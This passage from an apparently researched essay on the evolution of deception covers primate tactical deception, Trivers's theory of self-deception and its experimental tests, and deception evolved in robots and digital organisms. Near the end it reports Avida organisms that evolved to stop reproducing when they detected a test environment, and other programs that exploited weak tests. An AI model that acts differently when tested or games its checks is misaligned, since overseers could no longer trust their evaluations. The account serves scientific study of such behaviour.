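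The chimpanzees did this from their first trials, so they can't have learned it from rewards during the experiment. But they could already have learned a rule from years of competing with other chimpanzees, such as "approach where you can't see your rival's face". A chimpanzee could follow this rule successfully without any idea of what its rival can see, because a barrier usually blocks the view in both directions.

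In another study that year, Alicia Melis, Call and Tomasello tested chimpanzees with sounds. The person looked away from two clear tunnels that led to food. One tunnel made a loud noise when a chimpanzee opened it, and the chimpanzees preferred the silent one. A rule about faces can't explain that choice, although a dislike of loud noises might.

In 2006, Laurie Santos and colleagues offered free-ranging rhesus monkeys food in two containers, one with bells that rang and one with bells that didn't. The monkeys preferred the silent container when the person beside it was looking away. In a control condition, the person was already watching, so silence could not hide the theft. The monkeys then showed no clear preference, so noise alone evidently didn't put them off.

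Jonathan Flombaum and Santos had studied vision in the same way in 2005. Two people each stood by a grape, and the monkeys tended to steal from the one who couldn't see it. The monkeys might have learned that people with their backs turned are harmless, so the experimenters also tested subtler differences. In one test, each person held up a small barrier, one covering their eyes and the other covering their mouth. The monkeys stole from the person whose eyes were covered. Since each person had a barrier and a partly hidden face, neither of these can explain the monkeys' choice.

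People had studied these monkeys on their island for decades, so the monkeys could have learned that visible eyes mean trouble. But the controls show that they didn't simply steal whenever it seemed quiet. They took account of whether the competitor could detect them, whether or not they understood what seeing is.

### False alarms over food

Capuchins, which are South American monkeys, sometimes give predator alarm calls while competing for food and gain access to it when others flee, much as drongos do. Arousal could also explain these calls. A monkey kept from food by stronger animals may become agitated and call involuntarily, in which case it would benefit without having used the call as a tactic.

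Researchers have tested whether stress or anxiety explains deceptive alarm calls in wild tufted capuchins. Wheeler, Tiddi and Heistermann (2014), in *Competition-induced stress does not explain deceptive alarm calling in tufted capuchin monkeys*, concluded that a stress response to competition could not account for the calls. But Kean, Tiddi and colleagues (2017), in *Feeling anxious?*, found that anxiety was necessary for spontaneous false alarms, though not sufficient to explain when monkeys gave them. They suggest that some kind of decision may also play a part.

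So a capuchin may have to be anxious to give the call at all, but something else may determine whether an anxious capuchin calls. A capuchin that once gave a sincere alarm near food, and saw the others leave the food, could learn to call again without understanding what other monkeys believe. Controls for stress and anxiety don't address this possibility.

Capuchins often ignore alarm calls that they hear while competing for food. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* (Wheeler and Hammerschmidt, 2012) considers two explanations. Listeners might hear a difference between true and false calls, or they might discount any alarm given in that setting. The second explanation would require only that they learn to associate food with false alarms.

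Golden snub-nosed monkeys in China seem not to guard against deceptive alarm calls. In *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023) filmed a free-ranging group feeding, using ten cameras to identify the callers. Adult females were the most likely to give deceptive alarms. Unlike the capuchins, these monkeys responded more to alarms when competition for food was high, and the researchers found no direct evidence of counter-deception.

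### Ignorance and false belief

Keeping track of what a competitor saw earlier is more demanding than avoiding its gaze, which requires attention only to what it can see now. In 2001, Hare, Call and Tomasello let a subordinate chimpanzee watch food being hidden while a dominant chimpanzee either watched too or didn't. The subordinate was more likely to go for the food when the dominant had not seen where it was hidden.

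To test whether subordinates just avoid food that a dominant animal has looked at, the researchers sometimes replaced a dominant chimpanzee that had watched the food being hidden with another that had not. Subordinates treated the newcomer as uninformed, so they must have connected the sighting with a particular individual. But they could have done this by following a rule such as "a rival that was facing the food when it was hidden will go to it".

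False beliefs are harder still to understand, because the receiver will act on something that is no longer true. In 2016, Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and tracked their eyes. In the films, an actor saw an object or a character go into one of two hiding places, but did not know that it later left. When the actor returned, the apes tended to look first at the place where the actor would wrongly expect to find it. Byrne cites this as one reason many researchers now accept that great apes have some understanding of other minds.

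The apes might have followed the rule that people search where they last saw something. In 2019, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues tested this with two barriers that looked alike from a distance, though up close one was see-through and the other was opaque. Each ape had experience of only one type. The apes then watched an actor go behind such a barrier while someone moved the object. Only the apes that knew the barrier as opaque expected the actor to search in the old place. The actor behaved the same way in both cases, so the apes must have used their own experience to judge what the actor could see.

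Rhesus monkeys have done less well. In 2011, Drew Marticorena and colleagues found that the monkeys expected an informed person to search in the right place, but had no clear expectation about where a person with a false belief would search.

Recent work has added evidence that apes act on another's ignorance. In 2025, Luke Townrow and Krupenye tested three male bonobos with a human partner who would share a treat if he could find it under a cup. The partner saw someone hide the treat in only some trials. The bonobos pointed to the right cup sooner and more often when he had not seen. Three bonobos with long experience of people are a small and unusual sample, and they could have learned to point whenever something had blocked the partner's view. They were also informing their partner rather than deceiving him, though an animal that can tell when another lacks information could use that ability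 for either purpose.

None of these experiments requires apes to think about beliefs as people do. Byrne suggests that apes get a rough understanding by picking out patterns in the behaviour they observe. They may use this to predict what others will do, without the full understanding of beliefs that human adults express in language.

### From a lucky act to a tactic

In another commentary on Whiten and Byrne's article, the sociologist John Baldwin suggested that baboons, capuchins and apes could all have begun to deceive by accident. An act happens to mislead a companion, and the animal gets food or escapes an attack, which makes it more likely to repeat the act. With repetition, success and failure make the act subtler, and the animal generalizes it to new situations. Since this could start during play in infancy, an adult might have an impressive set of tricks without ever having thought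 about another animal's mind.

Byrne has come to a similar view of most of the records. He thinks the animals could have learned these tactics from natural coincidences, provided they already knew a lot about their companions and could pick up a new tactic in a few trials. The young baboon, for example, may once have screamed because an adult really threatened it, and then found itself alone with the food.

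Learning of this kind avoids much of the difficulty that a half-banded fly faces, because a baboon can stop making false screams if they bring no help. A failed attempt may lead to a beating or some mistrust, but screaming is already part of the baboon's normal behaviour and remains useful when the danger is real. The baboon needs only the ability to learn from the results of false screams, not a mutation that produces them.

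An animal may first deceive another by luck, then repeat the act out of habit because it was rewarded. In a possible third stage, it stops relying on the fixed habit and adjusts the act to what others can see or know.

Observers have seen parts of the first two stages. Jane Goodall watched a young chimpanzee, Figan, get up and walk away from a large group competing for bananas. The others followed him, and ten minutes later he came back alone and ate. Goodall thought the first time might have been a coincidence, but Figan did it again and again. Belle's changes of tactics also fit these stages, since each came after Rock had found a way around her previous tactic.

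However, these reports mostly don't show how the deception began. Whiten and Byrne asked their contributors how each deceptive act had started, and even the most careful observers could tell them almost nothing. Nobody reported the young baboon's first scream. Goodall can't have known whether Figan's first departure was an accident, and Figan might have copied the trick from another chimpanzee.

There is even less evidence that habits turn into deception guided by what others know. The experiments tested animals that already had years of social experience, so they show what those animals could do but not how they came to do it. Differences between species fit the proposed order. Learned deception seems widespread among monkeys and apes, while Byrne and Whiten found the records that imply an understanding of intentions mainly in great apes. But comparing living species can't show that one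 ability grew out of the other.

Byrne's own account of apes suggests that the ability to track other minds grew out of learning technical skills rather than deceiving companions. If deception had produced this ability, it should be most developed in the species with the most demanding social lives, yet several monkey species live in larger groups than any ape. Apes stand out more for their technical skills, such as using tools and preparing difficult foods in several steps. Byrne thinks that the ability to break another's actions into parts, which helps an ape learn these skills, also helps it understand social behaviour. Deceivers would then be reusing an ability that evolved for something else, much as the *Gorteria* daisy reuses a gene for expanding root cells.

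To distinguish these histories, researchers would have to follow young animals from before their first deceptive act. They could set up a competition in which an honest act sometimes misleads a rival by chance, and record whether the actor repeats it. Once a habit had formed, they could let the rival see the truth while keeping the actor's other cues the same. An animal relying on the habit would keep performing the act, at least until it stopped working, while one that took account of what its rival could see should stop on the first such trial.

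## Self-deception: Trivers's theory and its tests on people

While the chimpanzee Belle led Rock away from the hidden food, she still knew where it was. A deceiver in her position has to act on the truth while hiding it, and any sign of the truth can spoil the deception. In 1976 Robert Trivers suggested that people sometimes avoid this problem by not knowing the truth themselves.

Trivers suggested in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* that self-deception could evolve because it helps animals deceive others. If animals often deceive each other, selection should favour those that can spot deception. A deceiver that shows signs of knowing the truth will then do worse than one that doesn't, so selection may favour keeping some facts and motives out of the deceiver's awareness. If Trivers is right, natural selection doesn't always favour brains that form a more accurate picture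 of the world.

### The costs of lying

Trivers later developed the idea with the psychologist William von Hippel. According to von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, a liar bears three costs that someone who sincerely believes the same falsehood can mostly avoid:

- Lying produces cues. A liar may sound nervous, or look stiff from the effort of seeming calm.
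- Lying takes mental effort, because the liar has to keep the truth in mind while telling a different story.
- Lying invites punishment. People who find out that someone misled them are usually harsher if they think it was deliberate.

They also propose a benefit of self-deception that doesn't depend on any particular lie. People who overrate themselves show more confidence than their abilities justify, and others often reward confidence.

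Self-deception differs from ignorance in that the person avoids better information that is available. Suppose a man tells a buyer that his car runs well when its gearbox is failing. He is lying if he knows about the gearbox, and ignorant if it has never given any sign of trouble. If he has heard it grinding for weeks, but turned up the radio and put off seeing a mechanic, he is deceiving himself. All three cases count as deception under Searcy and Nowicki's definition, which ignores intentions.

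Self-deception can also harm the self-deceiver, because he acts on his false belief. A seller who has convinced himself that his car is safe may drive his family over a mountain pass in it before he sells it. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) note in *Deception and Self-Deception* that overconfident traders lose money and overconfident chief executives start more mergers that destroy value. For self-deception to evolve as Trivers proposed, its social benefits must outweigh losses like these.

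### One account instead of two

People can deceive themselves at several stages. The seller might avoid looking into the noise (biased search), blame it on cold weather (biased interpretation), or later remember hearing it only once, though he heard it every morning (biased memory).

An old puzzle is how one person can be both the deceiver and the deceived. On a strict definition, a self-deceiver holds two contradictory beliefs at once and is unaware of one of them. Von Hippel and Trivers think the mind is divided enough for this, for instance between conscious and unconscious memories. But self-deception can also be as simple as avoiding information. A seller who never has the gearbox checked may never come to believe it is failing, in which case he doesn't hold two contradictory beliefs about it.

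This could make self-deception easier to evolve than skilled lying. A skilled liar has to store the truth and the story separately, remember who has heard which, and control their face and voice, while a self-deceiver needs only one account. People already stop looking for information when they have had enough, read unclear evidence in a way that suits them, and forget things. If some of these faults happened to make people more persuasive, selection would only have to preserve them, or make them a little worse where they helped. This is an argument about what would be easy to evolve, and nobody has measured how much new mental machinery self-deception or skilled lying would need.

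### Deciding when to stop looking

Four decades passed before Trivers published an experiment on the idea. In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) gave people a persuasion task and measured how they gathered information and how persuasive they were.

In the experiment, as Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes it, researchers asked 306 online participants to write a speech about a fictional man called Mark, with a bonus that depended on how persuasive it was. Some had to make Mark seem likable, some had to make him seem unlikable, and the rest could give whatever impression they had formed. Before writing, they watched a series of short videos about him and could stop at any break. For some participants, Mark started by returning a wallet and recycling, and got worse until he was punching a friend and catcalling. Others saw his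 bad behaviour first.

Participants who had to make Mark likable stopped watching sooner if the pleasant videos came first. They also ended up liking him more, and other participants found their speeches more convincing. Participants who had to make him unlikable showed the reverse pattern.

This one experiment shows all the steps that Trivers's theory requires. But participants may have stopped early to save effort, since someone with a bonus for praising Mark has enough material after a few good deeds, and may not be protecting any belief about him. The evidence that opinion affected persuasiveness is weaker still, because the researchers could randomly assign the participants' goals and the order of the videos, but not their opinions of Mark. A participant who found it easy to think of nice things to say might have liked Mark more and written a better speech for that reason alone.

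### Confidence before an interview

Schwardmann and van der Weele avoided the second problem by manipulating confidence directly. In a laboratory in Munich, 288 people took a test of 15 visual puzzles. The researchers divided them into anonymous groups of four and told half of them, the contestants, that they could earn €15 by convincing interviewers that they had scored among the best two in their group. The other half, the control group, didn't yet know there would be interviews.

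Everyone then privately stated how likely they were to be in the top two. To encourage honest answers, the researchers gave each person either a bet on their own result or a lottery ticket, both with a €3 prize. Each person named the lowest odds at which they would prefer the ticket, and the computer drew the ticket's actual odds at random. Anyone who named a number they didn't believe risked getting the option they thought less likely to win.

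Contestants put their chances of being in the top two of four at 62.0% on average, and the control group put theirs at 57.8%. The true average was 50%. The control group, which expected no interview, was about two-thirds as overconfident as the contestants, so the wish to persuade can explain only the remaining 4 points or so.

That difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). Schwardmann and van der Weele acknowledge in the published version (2019) that it loses significance without one unusually pessimistic member of the control group. But in a second experiment with 400 people, the informed group was again more confident, at 60.8% compared with 54.4% (p = 0.006).

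To test whether confidence helped contestants, the researchers gave them a hint before their interviews. The computer showed each contestant a coloured ball indicating whether they were in the top two, and this hint was correct 75% of the time. Contestants with equally good results could therefore differ in confidence by luck. Members of the control group acted as interviewers, who earned more if they judged the contestants accurately. Each contestant met four interviewers and said only one sentence, which gave the probability that they were in the top two. The interviewer then had a few seconds to study the contestant's face and posture.

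Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the interviewer's rating by about 0.32 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). Roughly half of the effect came from confident contestants claiming higher numbers, and the rest presumably came from how they looked and sounded.

A contestant who saw a misleading ball was misinformed, not self-deceived. This part of the experiment shows that sincere confidence is persuasive, whatever its source. The second experiment tried to connect the two halves by telling some contestants about the interviews before they stated their beliefs and others only afterwards. The first group did no better in the interviews, but this was a weak test because the group's lead in confidence had almost disappeared by the end of them. The others may also have become more confident once they knew about the interviews.

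### Why a small bias costs so little

The benefit in these experiments was small. If the prospect of an interview raises a contestant's confidence by 4 to 6 points, and each of those points adds 0.32 points to their rating, the total gain is only 1 or 2 points out of 100.

But the cost was tiny. Suppose a contestant has a 58% chance of winning but believes it is 62%. The error matters only if the lottery ticket's odds fall between those two numbers, which happens about one time in 25. The contestant then keeps the worse bet and gives up, on average, a 2% chance of winning €3. The expected loss is about a quarter of a cent. If the same contestant believed 98%, it would be about 24 cents, so an error ten times as large costs a hundred times as much.

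In many decisions outside the laboratory, too, a slightly wrong belief changes only the choices that were already close, and choosing wrongly between two nearly equal options does little harm. If a bias of size b brings a persuasive benefit of a × b and does harm of c × b², a small enough bias always does more good than harm. The net benefit is greatest when b = a/(2c), and beyond twice that size the harm exceeds the benefit. Selection could then produce moderate overconfidence without the population passing through a fitness valley, and it would stop well short of delusion.

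The straight-line benefit is an assumption. Schwardmann and van der Weele fitted a straight line to their data, but interviewers may not notice a very small rise in confidence. If they don't, the first step brings almost no benefit, though it also does almost no harm.

### Debaters who come to believe their side

A brief interview about puzzles is an artificial setting. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) looked for the same kind of bias among 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating competitions. The organisers randomly assign teams to argue for or against a motion and give them 15 minutes to prepare, with no research allowed. Most debaters are experienced and want to win.

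Just before each debate, the researchers asked the debaters how likely certain factual statements were to be true. Each statement, if true, would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, for example, one statement was that more than 35% of UK citizens in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Accurate answers gave debaters a better chance of winning a cash prize.

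At the start of the competition, before the debaters knew their sides, those who would argue for and against the motion had the same average beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation they were 7 percentage points apart, each group leaning towards the facts that suited its side. They also differed by about 6 points on whether the side arguing for the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms. A debater's own skill couldn't affect those debates, so this gap reflected confidence in the case itself. When the debaters divided money between charities before the debate, there was only weak evidence that they favoured their own side's cause.

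The bias was persistent:

- After an hour of argument, debaters could name more points for the other side than before, but the gaps in belief remained about the same size.
- At the two online competitions, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80% as large when the researchers asked again on the second day.
- Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. Compared with neutral adjudicators, debaters gave up about €0.19 in expected winnings at the low stakes and €2 at the high stakes.

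When asked to predict the online debaters' answers, the adjudicators expected a gap of about 10 points in factual beliefs, and the actual gap was about 8.

Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that the average bias they found was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory experiments, after adjusting for how much answers varied. They suggest that earlier researchers may have chosen topics where bias was likely, and that journals may have favoured striking results. An exact replication of one classic experiment, in which people argued opposite sides of a fictitious trial, found effects about half the original size.

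Not all the laboratory effects were large. Soldà, von Hippel and two colleagues (2020) found that people overestimated their performance more when they expected to have to persuade others of it. When they could gather information about their performance, they searched in a way that brought more flattering news, and the added confidence made them more persuasive. In an earlier version of this work, which Schwardmann and colleagues include in their comparison, the prospect of persuasion raised people's estimates by only about two-thirds of a question on a scale from 0 to 31. Those participants wrote to persuade others, so a nervous face didn't matter. That may be why the effect was smaller than in the interview study, but the two experiments differed in many other ways.

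### Self-deception or ordinary error?

A debater who spends 15 minutes thinking up arguments for one side will know more arguments for that side. If she forgets to allow for the imbalance, her beliefs will shift that way even if she has no motive to deceive herself or anyone else. Schwardmann and colleagues found that this explains part of the effect. It could also explain why people who watched only Mark's good deeds liked him. Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, ask whether this kind of belief change is self-deception.

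In the trial experiment, some participants learned which side they were on before they read the case materials, and others only afterwards. Opponents who learned their sides before reading disagreed more about what a fair settlement would be. People therefore seem to distort evidence more easily while taking it in than afterwards, as von Hippel and Trivers would expect if self-deception mostly works by keeping people from learning the truth. But the result would be the same if readers simply paid more attention to evidence that helped their side.

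The interview experiments are harder to explain this way. Contestants and the control group had taken the same test and had no new evidence to read, but only the contestants expected to have to persuade someone. The contestants could still have searched their memories for puzzles they were sure they had solved, but they would have done so because they wanted to persuade.

Even so, contestants may have wanted to persuade themselves for some other reason. In their second experiment, Schwardmann and van der Weele asked people how much they thought confidence helped in the interviews. The prospect of an interview raised confidence more among those who thought it helped a lot, though this result was only marginally significant. They also tested whether people were trying to feel less guilty about lying, indulging in wishful thinking, or trying to look consistent to the experimenter, and found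 no evidence for any of these. But the estimates were imprecise. The estimated effect of wishful thinking was a little under half that of persuasion, and the true effect could easily be just as large.

Many psychologists have thought that people overrate themselves because it feels good or keeps them motivated. Trivers's supporters reply that feeling good doesn't by itself help anyone survive or reproduce, and that selection could have made people more motivated without distorting their beliefs. But a critic could raise a similar objection to Trivers's theory and ask why selection didn't just make people calmer liars. Biased beliefs may have been easier to evolve than either alternative.

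Von Hippel and colleagues compared the explanations by following almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys for two years. Scientific American reports that boys who overrated their athletic ability or intelligence did not later have better mental health, sporting results or marks. Those who overrated their athletic ability became more popular, but those who overrated their intelligence did not. The researchers suggest that intelligence may matter less for popularity among teenage boys. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the study supports the social theory for only one of the two traits.

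The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier doubts that overconfidence helps people in the long run, since others may eventually find out what they can really do. A four-round interview can't test this, because the contestant never meets the interviewers again after they learn that he or she exaggerated. Mercier also considers the term "self-deception" misleading, because no part of the mind deliberately fools another part that is the "self". Schwardmann and van der Weele use it only as a metaphor for a belief that changes because of what holding it will achieve. The choice of word matters less to the theory than whether such beliefs help people persuade others.

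### The lie-detection objection

Trivers's argument assumes that receivers are good at spotting deception, but people don't seem to be. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined about 200 studies in which people judged whether statements were true. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies. If these figures apply generally, a liar who became perfectly sincere would convince only 8 more people in every 100.

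Suppose, for illustration, that a speaker gains 10 when a listener believes them and loses 10 when the listener doesn't. A liar then gains 0.6 on average and a sincere speaker 2.2, so sincerity helps only if the false belief loses the speaker less than 1.6 in other ways. If listeners punish an honest mistake half as hard as a lie, the sincere speaker gains about 4.2. That is about 3.6 more than the liar, and most of the difference comes from the lighter punishment.

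So the theory could survive with weak cues if punishment matters enough. But listeners can be lenient towards sincere speakers only if they can tell who was sincere, and listeners who can't spot lies will often believe a liar who says "I honestly thought so". Sincerity would protect people best where other evidence later reveals what they knew, for example when a mechanic remembers warning the seller about his gearbox.

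The usual reply is that laboratory studies underestimate how well people detect lies. A volunteer who lies to a stranger about something trivial has little reason to be nervous. Outside the laboratory, spouses know each other's habits, and recruiters and loan officers have training and can ask further questions. To make their interviewers more like these people, Schwardmann and van der Weele gave them a three-minute lesson on signs of lying, such as fidgeting and fast breathing, in a third of the first experiment's sessions. If Trivers is right, sincere confidence should have influenced these interviewers more than untrained ones. It appeared not to influence them at all, but only seven of the 48 contestants in those sessions had received a misleading hint, too few to separate the effect of confidence from that of ability.

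Another possible reply, that detection looks poor because deceivers have evolved to fool themselves, doesn't fit the evidence very well. The liars in most detection studies know they are lying, and according to the theory those are the people who should give themselves away.

Recent work suggests that speakers expect their lies to show. In *Why Don't People Lie More* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025), participants recorded true and false video messages about news events, and wrongly expected viewers to find the true ones more believable. Most participants lied when they had a financial incentive to do so, but most told the truth when they also had to persuade viewers.

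If people think their lies are obvious, they have a motive to convince themselves first, even when their listeners would have believed the lie anyway. That could explain why people deceive themselves today even if listeners are poor at detecting lies. But it doesn't explain why selection would favour self-deception, since that depends on whether listeners really notice lies. The belief that lies are obvious might be left over from small communities where people knew each other well and lies were easier to detect, but there is no direct evidence of how well people there detected them.

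### What benefits today reveal about origins

These experiments, mostly on students, debaters and online workers, show that the wish to persuade can bias beliefs and that sincere confidence can persuade. They don't show that people who deceived themselves left more descendants, or that the bias spread for that reason. Biologists can trace a butterfly's wing pattern to a gene and place the pattern on an evolutionary tree, but nobody has done either for self-deception.

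The biases may have existed before they had any social use. A person who stops searching early saves time, and one who remembers successes better than failures may be more willing to try again. If such habits later helped people persuade each other, selection could have kept or strengthened them. Trivers would then be right about why people still deceive themselves, but not about how the biases began.

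People might also learn during their lives that believing in a case helps them win it. The debaters provide a little evidence about this. Those whose beliefs happened to fit the side they had drawn received higher scores, so debaters could have learned from experience that belief helps. But those with more than the median experience had a gap in factual beliefs only about half as large as the others', and were no more confident in their side.

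## Deception evolved in robots and computer populations

Nobody has watched a natural deception evolve from its beginning, but researchers can come closer to doing so with artificial evolution. In these experiments, computer programs or simulated robots reproduce with random errors, and the more successful ones leave more copies. The computer can store every generation, and researchers can repeat the run as often as they like.

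### What artificial evolution can record

Avida is a program that runs populations of "digital organisms", strings of commands that copy themselves, and records every mutation. A team that includes researchers at Michigan State University developed it over more than a decade. In an experiment described in Discover (2005), the team ran 50 populations for 16,000 generations. Organisms in 23 of them evolved the ability to compare two binary numbers digit by digit, which takes 19 commands in the shortest version a programmer could write. The team traced the ancestry of these organisms and found that some ancestors had harmful mutations that slowed their copying until later mutations sped it up again. These lineages had crossed small fitness valleys, which is very hard to establish from living butterflies.

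The drawback of these experiments is that the experimenter decides what can vary and what is rewarded. *From Cues to Signals* (Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues, 2014) used Avida to evolve mimicry in prey whose predators at first had no response to warning signals. Half of the prey born were poisonous, a quarter were safe to eat, and a quarter were safe but could evolve to look like another type. When eating poisonous prey destroyed at least 30% of a predator's stored food, predators nearly always evolved to avoid the poisonous type, and the potential mimics came to prefer its appearance. With weaker poison, the potential mimics still changed their appearance but showed no clear preference for the poisonous type.

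This supports the idea that receivers must already respond to a signal before copying it gives an advantage. It can't show how mimics cross the fitness valley, because a single instruction changed a mimic's displayed type completely and the design allowed no partial resemblance.

### Robots that signal with light

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) evolved simulated robots in groups of ten, then loaded the evolved controllers into real robots, which behaved the same way. Each group searched a three-metre-square arena that held a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc beneath each one. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison.

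Every robot also had a ring of blue lights that the others could see. Turning the lights on carried no direct penalty, but only eight robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away. A robot that attracted others to the food could therefore lose its own place.

A small neural network controlled each robot. Its ten inputs were the red and blue light in each of four directions and the readings from two sensors, one for food and one for poison. Its three outputs set the speeds of the robot's two tracks and turned its blue light on or off. Each of the 30 connections from an input to an output had a weight between −1 and 1, which set how strongly the input raised or lowered the output. Each weight was a gene. For example, a strongly negative weight between the food sensor and the light tends to make a robot turn its light off when it feeds.

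The genes started out random. In each generation, the researchers chose 200 parents from 1,000 robots, recombined and mutated their genes, and formed 100 new groups. They ran 20 separate populations for 500 generations under each of four conditions. The conditions varied whether group members were identical or unrelated, and whether the parents were the best individual robots or robots from the best groups.

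In three of the four conditions, groups with working lights found food more efficiently than groups without them. When identical robots competed as groups, 12 populations evolved to shine near the food and eight to shine near the poison. Shining near food worked better, with an average score of about 260 compared with 197, but none of the eight switched to it in the last 200 generations. Changing only the signal or only the response would have ruined a working system, so Floreano and colleagues describe the two systems as peaks with a valley between them. In the other two conditions, where robots shone at the poison only about a fifth of the time, four populations switched, presumably because switching reduced their performance less.

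Deception evolved only when unrelated robots competed as individuals. These robots tended to emit blue light when far from the food, and their groups did worse than groups with no lights. In 17 of the 20 populations, the robots still approached blue light, which seems odd because it tended to lead them away from food.

### From accidental cue to hidden information

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) found out how this happens by following unrelated robots generation by generation. They used almost the same set-up, with 33 genes per robot, and again ran 20 populations for 500 generations.

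The researchers first made the lights flash at random, so that the robots could not evolve to control them. Robots that found the food stayed there, and their combined light made the area brighter as they gathered. After the second generation, blue light was reliably stronger near the food. After the ninth, the robots had evolved to approach blue light. Their lights had become a useful cue to where the food was, even though none of the robots was signalling.

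The researchers then let the lights evolve too. To measure how much the light revealed about the food's location, they ranked the four quarters of a robot's view by brightness and recorded how often the food lay in each. The score is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if brightness always identifies the right quarter. It peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, which is roughly the score if the food is in the brightest quarter 52% of the time, instead of the 25% expected by chance, and equally often in each of the other three.

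By then the light was drawing competitors to the food, and robots that shone less while feeding left more offspring. The score fell steeply until about generation 46. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to shine near the food than near the poison. The receivers were slower to change. Their attraction to blue light kept rising until about generation 36, some 20 generations after the light had begun to lose its value, then declined until about generation 200 but never disappeared.

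This explains why the robots in the 2007 study followed a misleading light. They had evolved to respond to it when it was an honest, accidental cue. By the receiver's threshold rule, responding remained worthwhile as long as the light was right often enough. The deceivers also had no obvious intermediate stage that would have left them worse off, because a robot that shone slightly less at the food lost nothing and kept slightly more of the food for itself. However, the published results are mostly population averages, so they don't show whether individual mutations dimmed the lights a little or switched them off.

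It is debatable how much of this counts as deception. Mitri and colleagues call it suppressing information, while National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* calls it deception. A dark robot beside the food sends no signal, much like the sea dragon that other animals fail to notice. A robot that shines away from the food does send a false signal, and Floreano and colleagues suggested that this behavior evolved because it reduced competition at the food. But the robots began by shining at random everywhere, and selection reduced the light most where it did the most harm to the robot shining, so some of the misleading light may have been left over from that random start.

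### Why some information survives

By the end, robots near food still shone about 12% of the time. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weakening selection. Shining near food harms a robot only if the light attracts other robots. As the light becomes less informative, other robots respond to it less, so shining does less harm. Eventually selection is too weak to remove robots that shine near food as fast as mutation produces them.

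Suppose, with invented figures, that mutation turns the light back on in 1% of the offspring of dark robots. If robots that shine near food have 10% fewer offspring, they will settle at about 10% of the population (1% divided by 10%). If the others become less attracted to the light and the reduction shrinks to 2%, robots that shine will settle at about 50%. But with that much light near the food, following it would again help robots find food, so attraction would rise and shining would reduce offspring by more. The share of robots that shine should therefore settle between 10% and 50%.

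The robot experiments partly support this explanation. Selection against shining near food was generally stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations. The researchers also reduced mutation and recombination a hundredfold after generation 250. Shining near food fell by only a third, much less than the simple calculation predicts, so selection may have been extremely weak, or 250 generations may have been too short. The light also revealed the food's location as much as before, because the robots had become better at finding food and more of them gathered there.

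Weak selection also left the robots very different from one another. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never emitted light near food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. About a third avoided blue light, though the average robot was attracted to it. A population can therefore include both individuals that consistently conceal food and individuals that signal it fairly honestly.

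### Digital organisms that played dead

Charles Ofria, who directed the Digital Evolution Laboratory at Michigan State, accidentally produced deception of a receiver that, unlike those in the robot experiments, could not evolve. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, includes the story.

Ofria was studying how Avida organisms cope with high mutation rates. Organisms that perform certain calculations on the numbers they receive can run their code faster, and so copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to prevent this kind of improvement so he could study resistance to harmful mutations separately. After each mutation, the system paused, put the mutant in a test environment by itself, and measured how fast it copied itself. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

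Copying rates stayed level at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. He eventually discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them. They seemed not to reproduce in the test, even though they reproduced faster than their ancestors in the main population.

Ofria then changed the test so that its inputs varied randomly, as they did in the main population. This helped, but copying rates still rose. The organisms now used the random inputs to perform the useful calculations only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of appearing slow during its test and surviving. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and, as the population ran, deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than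 its ancestors.

This fits Searcy and Nowicki's definition of deception well. The test detected slow copying and spared the organism, which would have been the right response if the organism also copied slowly outside the test. The organism benefited because it copied faster there.

No organism had to know about the test. Lehman and colleagues don't give the sequence of mutations, but the system's rules suggest how the trick could have begun. Suppose a mutation makes an organism stop copying when it receives the test's numbers. The mutant copies more slowly than its parent in the test, so the system doesn't delete it. It loses little in the main population if it seldom receives those numbers there. Any later mutation that speeds up its descendants also passes, because they still stop copying in the test. The system deletes every fast organism that doesn't stop. If the survivors leave 10%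 more copies per generation than their rivals, their numbers relative to those rivals double about every seven generations.

On this account, the first step carried almost no disadvantage and the later ones were useful immediately. The second trick works by the same arithmetic, since a lineage that loses half its founders in a test can make up the loss in about seven generations with the same advantage, at least until another mutation triggers another test.

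Other programs in the collection also exploited weak tests, but without behaving differently when tested. One program that was supposed to sort lists of numbers evolved to return an empty list, which the test accepted because nothing in it was out of order. In another experiment, neural networks were supposed to learn which objects were edible, but food and poison always alternated, so the networks evolved to alternate between eating and not eating. Randomising the order solved that problem completely, but in Ofria's experiment the programs evolved a different way to evade the test after the inputs were randomised.

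Ofria's account shows that a population can evolve to behave differently when tested, but not how often this happens. It comes from a collection whose editors were looking for surprising cases and chose from 90 submissions.

### Language-model agents that revise their strategies

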